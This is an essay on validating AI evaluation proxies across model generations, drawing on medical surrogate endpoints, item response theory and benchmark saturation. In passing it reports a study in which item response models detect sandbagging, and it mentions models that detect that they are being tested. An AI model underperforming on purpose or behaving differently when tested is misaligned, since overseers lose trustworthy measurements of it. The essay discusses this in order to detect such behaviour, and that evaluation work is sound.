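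3. The surrogate predicts the clinical endpoint.
4. The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the clinical endpoint.

The fourth condition is the most demanding. In symbols, it is

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is a patient's risk at time t, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment the patient received. Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment should not change our estimate of the risk.

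For an AI proxy, S is the score, Z is how the developer built the model, and the target quantity replaces the risk. Two models with the same score should then be equally good on average, however their developers trained them. The 2025 translation system trained on automatic metrics broke this condition by outscoring systems that human raters preferred.

### The heart drugs that met three conditions

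After a heart attack, people who often have extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors prescribed some drugs because they suppress the extra beats. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors did so without verified evidence that the drugs reduced sudden deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the practice on 1,498 patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that 755 of them received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early, after an average of 10 months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and 3.6 times as likely to die of a disturbed heart rhythm (1.7 to 7.9).

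The drugs changed both the surrogate and the death rate, and the surrogate predicted deaths, so only the fourth condition failed. Suppose that 10% of untreated patients with frequent extra beats die within a year, compared with 4% of those with few. A drug removes the extra beats but causes fatal rhythm disturbances of its own in another 8% of patients. A treated patient with few extra beats then has a 12% risk of death, compared with 4% for an untreated patient with equally few. Anyone who studied only untreated patients would find that extra beats predict death just as well as before.

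The AI equivalent of studying untreated patients is validating a proxy only on models whose developers did not train towards it.

### Many patients, few trials

Weir and Taylor describe two levels of evidence for a surrogate. At the patient level, patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. At the trial level, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. A regulator judging a new drug needs trial-level evidence, to which each trial contributes only one data point.

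The same distinction explains why a validation study with thousands of labels can still have a small sample. Evidence that a judge can separate one model's good answers from its bad ones is patient-level. Whether a new model with higher marks is better is a trial-level question, and each model contributes one data point to it. The shop's check in the first section had eight data points at this level, however many replies the staff read.

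The surrogate threshold effect is a useful summary of trial-level evidence. It is the smallest improvement in the surrogate from which one can infer any improvement in the clinical endpoint. The 3-point BLEU gap estimated from the 2025 translation results is a rough equivalent.

Some surrogates do pass. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* tests whether a patient's condition two or three years after treatment for a throat cancer can stand in for survival at five years. Survival without disease progression and survival without treatment failure both met Prentice's third and fourth conditions. But the analysis covers a single trial, and it counts the fourth condition as met because the treatment had no statistically significant further effect. A trial too small to detect such an effect could give the same result. Weir and Taylor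 quote guidance for Britain's health-assessment agency that warns against relying on patient-level association alone, especially from one trial.

A failed validation also applies to only a limited range of cases. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* and *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* both argue that doctors overgeneralised from CAST. The trial's patients had all had heart attacks, most of them recent, and few had had blood flow to the heart restored. Guidelines later advised against the same class of drugs for other heart conditions, including some CAST had not studied. Similarly, a judge that fails on olympiad mathematics may still be valid for customer service.

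### When the same question is harder for one group

Prentice's fourth condition applies to a whole score. Psychologists apply a similar condition, called measurement invariance, to single questions. It holds if equally able people from different groups have the same chance of answering each question correctly. A question that breaks the condition shows differential item functioning.

The invented example below splits models into a high group and a low group by their scores on the rest of the test. Model family A is stronger overall than family B, so most of A's models are in the high group and most of B's are in the low group. The figures are the percentages of models that answer each question correctly.

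| Score on the rest of the test | Question 1, family A | Question 1, family B | Question 2, family A | Question 2, family B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Middle | 70 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| High | 90 | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| All models | 80 | 60 | 80 | 40 |

Family A does better on both questions. Question 1 is still fair, because its 20-point gap arises only from A having more strong models. Question 2 is harder for B's models than for equally strong models from A. If 10 out of 100 questions were like question 2, a model from B would score 2 points lower than an equally strong model from A.

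A model's score may depend on something that has little to do with the ability under test. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives the example of a logic puzzle whose answer must follow a complicated format. A model can solve the puzzle and still lose the point for getting the format wrong. If one developer trains its models on that format and another doesn't, the first developer's models will have an advantage.

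*Position* (2025) argues against assuming measurement invariance between language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees and on different data. Tuning a model on legal questions may raise its score on a general test that includes law, but it would be odd to say the model had become more intelligent in general. The paper still accepts leaderboards as a way to rank models on a fixed set of questions.

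### Searching for such questions

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, ran this kind of search on HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to get a model to do something harmful. They sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by how readily they refused, then looked for prompts on which models in the same band but from different companies gave different results.

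With 398 prompts, testing each at the usual 5% level would flag about 20 by chance. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 sets of results with no real difference between the companies, and flagged a prompt only if its difference was larger than the largest difference in 95% of the simulations. They found 13 such prompts.

HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately on each kind, only one prompt was still flagged. A likely explanation is that two models can get the same total score with different strengths. If one is better at declining dangerous requests and the other at not reproducing song lyrics, matching them on the total makes individual prompts look unfair. But Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that matching on narrower scores can also hide real differences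 between companies.

Searches that compare model generations seem to be rare, and they are harder because the method needs old and new models of equal ability. If the weakest new model scores 90% and the best old one 85%, no models can be matched. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) avoids matching in a similar situation by ranking a benchmark's questions by difficulty and comparing the rankings across translations. An evaluator could compare the rankings for older and newer models in the same way, as long as the newer ones still get enough questions wrong to produce a ranking.

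These methods can't detect a change that affects every question equally. If a new generation of models had seen the whole test in training and found each question easier by a similar amount, the models would look more able. Detecting such a change requires a measurement from outside the test.

Simpler comparisons show that results can change a lot between generations. *The Moving Target* (2026) reports 40 comparisons between neighbouring generations of open chat models on trustworthiness benchmarks. Scores changed by 8.0 points on average, whereas a simplified calculation predicts a change of about 2.2 points from chance. Of the changes, 47.5% were for the worse. An evaluator therefore can't reuse the previous generation's results, although these changes don't show that the questions measure something different in newer models.

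### Step 1: write down the claim

The theory leads to a six-step procedure. The first step is to record exactly what the original validation established. For the shop's marker, the record might be that on refund questions in English, its marks were within 4 points of the staff's for eight named chatbots that scored between 40% and 85% and did not reason at length before answering. The record should also include whether the marker was accurate about the chatbots' ranking, their scores or both.

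The record should also include the settings. Ling and colleagues advise keeping the judge, prompts and surrounding software the same when comparing a shortened benchmark with the full one, and assessing any change to them separately. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a different result comes from the new model or the new settings.

### Step 2: back-test by date and by strength

A back-test uses old data to check how the proxy would have performed in the past. The evaluator picks a past date, fits or validates the proxy using only models released before that date, then compares the proxy with the target quantity on later models.

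A back-test checks a proxy on models released after all the ones it was fitted to, so holding some models out of the fitting isn't enough by itself. For one benchmark, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) fits an item response model to the results of 4,680 language models and tests it on 521 others. This is a back-test only if all 521 came out later than the 4,680. The BenchPress test met that condition because it predicted each model's scores using only earlier releases.

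As with core sets, splitting models by date can make a proxy look more reliable than it is for frontier models, while splitting them by strength can be a harder test than real use.

Combining the two most closely matches how a proxy is used in practice. The evaluator goes through past releases in order and picks out each model that was stronger than all earlier ones. For each of these, the evaluator applies the proxy using only data from earlier models and records its error on the new one. This leaves few cases, perhaps ten in several years. If the proxy works in all ten, its true failure rate on such models could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval, treating the ten as independent).

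### Step 3: measure how unlike the others the new model is

Before collecting expensive labels, the evaluator can compare the new model's answers with those of the validation models, for example by using the similarity index from tests of core sets. A low value may mean only that the new model makes fewer mistakes.

The overall score is a poor guide to how alike two models are. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) points out that a gain of 2 percentage points between two versions of a model can come from different patterns of change. On a test of 100 questions, the new version might gain two questions that the old one got wrong and lose none that it got right, or it might gain 20 and lose 18. In the second case, the new version is much less like its predecessor, and a core set chosen from the predecessor's results may no longer represent the benchmark.

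Some of these changes are noise, because a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. *Beyond the Mean* therefore has the model answer each question repeatedly. If a model gets a question right in 9 of 10 attempts and its successor in 4 of 10, the difference is about 2.8 times its standard error and probably real. A fall from 7 to 5 is less than one standard error and could easily be chance.

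Item response models can also reveal unusual patterns of answers, because a language model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones doesn't fit them well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, and reports that they can detect simple forms of sandbagging, in which a language model underperforms on purpose. They can also detect when a company has replaced the language model behind an online service. This helps in checking whether a proxy still applies, because the service may keep its name after the model the proxy was validated on has been replaced.

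A new model may also be too strong for the existing questions. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a method that keeps only questions that at least one reference model answers correctly 20% to 80% of the time. These questions measure another model's ability accurately only if that ability falls within the range of the reference models. For a model outside that range, the method generates new questions near the limit of what the model can do and places them on the same difficulty scale as the existing ones.

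### Step 4: collect fresh ground-truth labels

To establish that the proxy still works on the new model, the evaluator has to measure the target quantity on a random sample of that model's answers. None of the earlier steps can establish this.

The number of labels depends on how large a failure the evaluator wants to detect. Let p₀ be the old agreement rate between the proxy and the labels, and p₁ the lower rate that would cause concern. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number needed is

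n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

For a fall from 85% to 75%, this is

n = (1.96 × 0.357 + 0.84 × 0.433)² / 0.10² ≈ 115

The formula treats the old 85% as exact. If that figure came from a sample the same size as the new one, the evaluator needs about twice as many new labels. The table gives both figures.

| Agreement falls from 85% to | Labels needed if the 85% is exact | Labels needed if the 85% came from a sample of equal size |
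|---|---|---|
| 75% | 115 | 250 |
| 80% | 430 | 905 |
| 82% | 1,165 | 2,400 |

Detecting a large failure therefore takes little time when each label takes a few minutes. An expert who needs ten minutes per answer could produce 115 labels in about 19 hours, or 430 in about 72 hours. In studies of whether a model helps people with laboratory work, each data point is a volunteer who attends for several weeks, so samples of the same size would be very expensive.

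A proxy may have become less accurate even if a test finds no significant fall in its agreement with the labels. If the proxy agrees with 84% of 115 labels, the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 91%, so the true rate could be 8 points lower than before.

The evaluator should also count the disagreements in each direction. At 85% agreement, 115 labels include about 17 disagreements. If the proxy marked the answer too low in 14 of them and too high in 3, it understates the new model's score by (14 − 3)/115, or nearly 10 points. If errors in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 80 times. An evaluator who looked only at the agreement rate would miss the problem if the rate was the same as for the old models. The same labels can then be used to correct the score by the method described for judges.

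### Step 5: run the old and new measures side by side

When a proxy no longer works, evaluators may replace it with a harder benchmark or a better judge. They should run the old and new proxies on the same models for a while, including some older models, because otherwise a change in the measure can look like a change in the models. For instance, when METR enlarged its set of tasks, its estimate of one existing model's time horizon rose by more than half.

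The measures can be linked in two ways. One is to keep some questions the same in both tests. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) recommends these anchor questions, whose difficulty the statistical model holds constant over time. The other is to give both tests to the same models, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* does to put different sets of questions on one scale.

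Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on the old test and 40%, 55% and 70% on the new one. These results fit the line

new = 1.5 × old − 50

A fourth model scores 90% on the old test, so the line predicts 85% on the new one, but the model scores 65%. Its developer may have trained it on material like the old test, or the new test may contain something it is unusually bad at. The comparison can't show which, so this is a good model to collect ground-truth labels for.

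Anchor questions also become unreliable if they leak into training data. They become easier for new models, so linking the tests through them will make the other questions seem harder than they are.

Some replacements are repaired versions of the same benchmark. Ling and colleagues distinguish repairing a benchmark from shortening it, because repair removes flawed questions and may change scores on purpose. They say a repaired benchmark needs to be validated as a new one.

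### Step 6: decide in advance what would retire the proxy

The people who check a proxy often have reasons to keep it. It is cheap to run, they have years of results from it, and it may make their own model look good. If the proxy does badly in a check, they can usually find something unusual about the sample to blame. Excusing a bad result is harder if they wrote down what would count as failure before the labels arrived.

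The shop's manager might set the limit at 75% agreement. The shop keeps using the marker if the whole 95% interval is above the limit and retires it if the whole interval is below. If the interval includes 75%, the staff label more replies. The limit should depend on the decision the score is used for, since a marker too inaccurate to choose between two leading chatbots may still be accurate enough to reject a very bad one.

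The rule should account for repeated checks. If agreement never changes, a test at the 5% level run on ten new models in turn still has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The evaluator could use a stricter level or require a second sample to confirm the first.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) recommend that benchmark makers set out at the design stage how they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark once the leading models become statistically indistinguishable. This is a sensible rule for tests used to rank models. A proxy used to estimate each model's absolute level needs a rule about accuracy, because it could separate the leading models clearly and still be wrong about all of them.

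### How often researchers check

*Measuring what Matters*, a study led by the University of Oxford, gives the broadest picture of current practice. Its 29 reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024.

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
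| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |

Contested ideas, such as harmlessness, accounted for 47.8% of the definitions. The "evidence" in the second row could be fairly weak, because *Measuring what Matters* counts papers that merely argued that their design reflected what users want. The individual figures are also approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged a moderate 0.52.

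The review ends with a checklist under eight headings:

- define what the benchmark measures
- measure only that
- choose representative tasks
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for contamination
- compare models statistically
- analyse errors
- justify the benchmark's validity

The checklist covers parts of steps 1, 4 and 5. It recommends that researchers justify their sample size, compare results on the old and new versions if they adapt an older benchmark, and keep some questions private for later use. But it has no item about repeating the validation on later models, so a benchmark that meets every item at release could be misleading two years later.

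### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 widely used text benchmarks after release. They compare the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and calculate

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m]

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The denominator of R estimates the noise in the gap between the two scores, and m is the effective number of questions. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of 0.7 or more), and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

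The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference either, though only eight of the benchmarks were private.

The totals depend heavily on one choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of questions so that very large benchmarks would not dominate. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 86%, the index is 0.79 (high) with m = √1,000 ≈ 32, but 0.0005 (very low) with m = 1,000. Akhtar and colleagues report that switching to the full number left the order of the benchmarks much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank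 by saturation than for how many are saturated.

The index can also be high when the top models all do equally badly. Retiring such a benchmark would be a mistake, because it may separate later models.

Safety tests have the same problem. Stewart and colleagues began with four datasets that might measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the models passed an average of 92% to 94% of the prompts, which left too little variation to study. Claims based on this collection that one model refuses more reliably than another therefore depend almost entirely on the fourth dataset.

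### What if nobody can supply the ground truth?

The procedure depends on trustworthy labels, which are hardest to get for the models that most need checking. If a model knows more than the available experts, the experts' labels may be wrong more often than the proxy's.

This can make a good proxy look broken. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and the proxy marks 95% of answers correctly. Experts also label 95% of the old models' answers correctly, but only 80% of a new model's, because its work is harder to follow. If the proxy and the experts make their mistakes independently, their agreement on the old models is

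0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

On the new model, it is

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77%

The proxy's agreement with expert labels has fallen by 13.5 points, although the proxy is as accurate as before. Having two experts label the same answers helps to identify the cause. Under the same assumptions, the experts' agreement with each other would fall from 90.5% to 68%. If experts agree much less than they used to, the evaluator should suspect the labels before retiring the proxy.

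A more direct solution is to check the proxy on tasks whose answers can be verified without expert judgement. A computer can check a formal proof or a solution to an equation, however capable the model that produced it. The evaluator can then see whether a judge recognises correct answers that are beyond the judge's own ability. But this validates the judge only on verifiable tasks, and applying the result to legal advice or research strategy is another extrapolation. Automatic checks also contain errors, as the audits of coding benchmarks found.

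For other tasks, the correct answer may become available later. Experts who can't tell whether a proposed chemical reaction will work can find out by running it, and a forecast is easy to check once the event has happened. Medicine does this formally through conditional approvals, in which regulators approve a drug based on a surrogate and later trials measure the outcome itself. Weir and Taylor recommend that regulators use these approvals more. An AI developer could similarly release a model with restrictions, record the proxy's predictions, and compare them with what happens in use.

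Confirmatory trials suit AI models less well than drugs because developers replace their models within months, whereas a drug stays the same throughout its trial. By the time the outcome is known, the result applies to an old model, though it still adds a data point to the next back-test. For severe harms, waiting for the outcome defeats the purpose of the test.

Evaluators can also use several proxies that fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three proxies misses a serious fault 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases. If half of each proxy's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as the model detecting that it is being tested, all three miss it in about 10% of cases. A fourth proxy with the same weakness would barely reduce that rate.

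Running many tests does not guarantee independent evidence. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* finds that three underlying factors (refusal strictness, truthfulness and context-dependent harm) account for most of the differences between models on eight safety benchmarks. Combining a judge, an automatic check and a few long expert reviews would probably provide more protection than combining three judges.

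When expert time is scarce, experts can start with the answers on which proxies disagree. If a judge and an automatic check agree on 900 of 1,000 answers, experts can concentrate on the other 100, plus a random sample of the 900 in case both proxies share a mistake. If experts can't judge the answers either, the evaluator can still publish the score, with a statement that nobody has validated it for models this strong.
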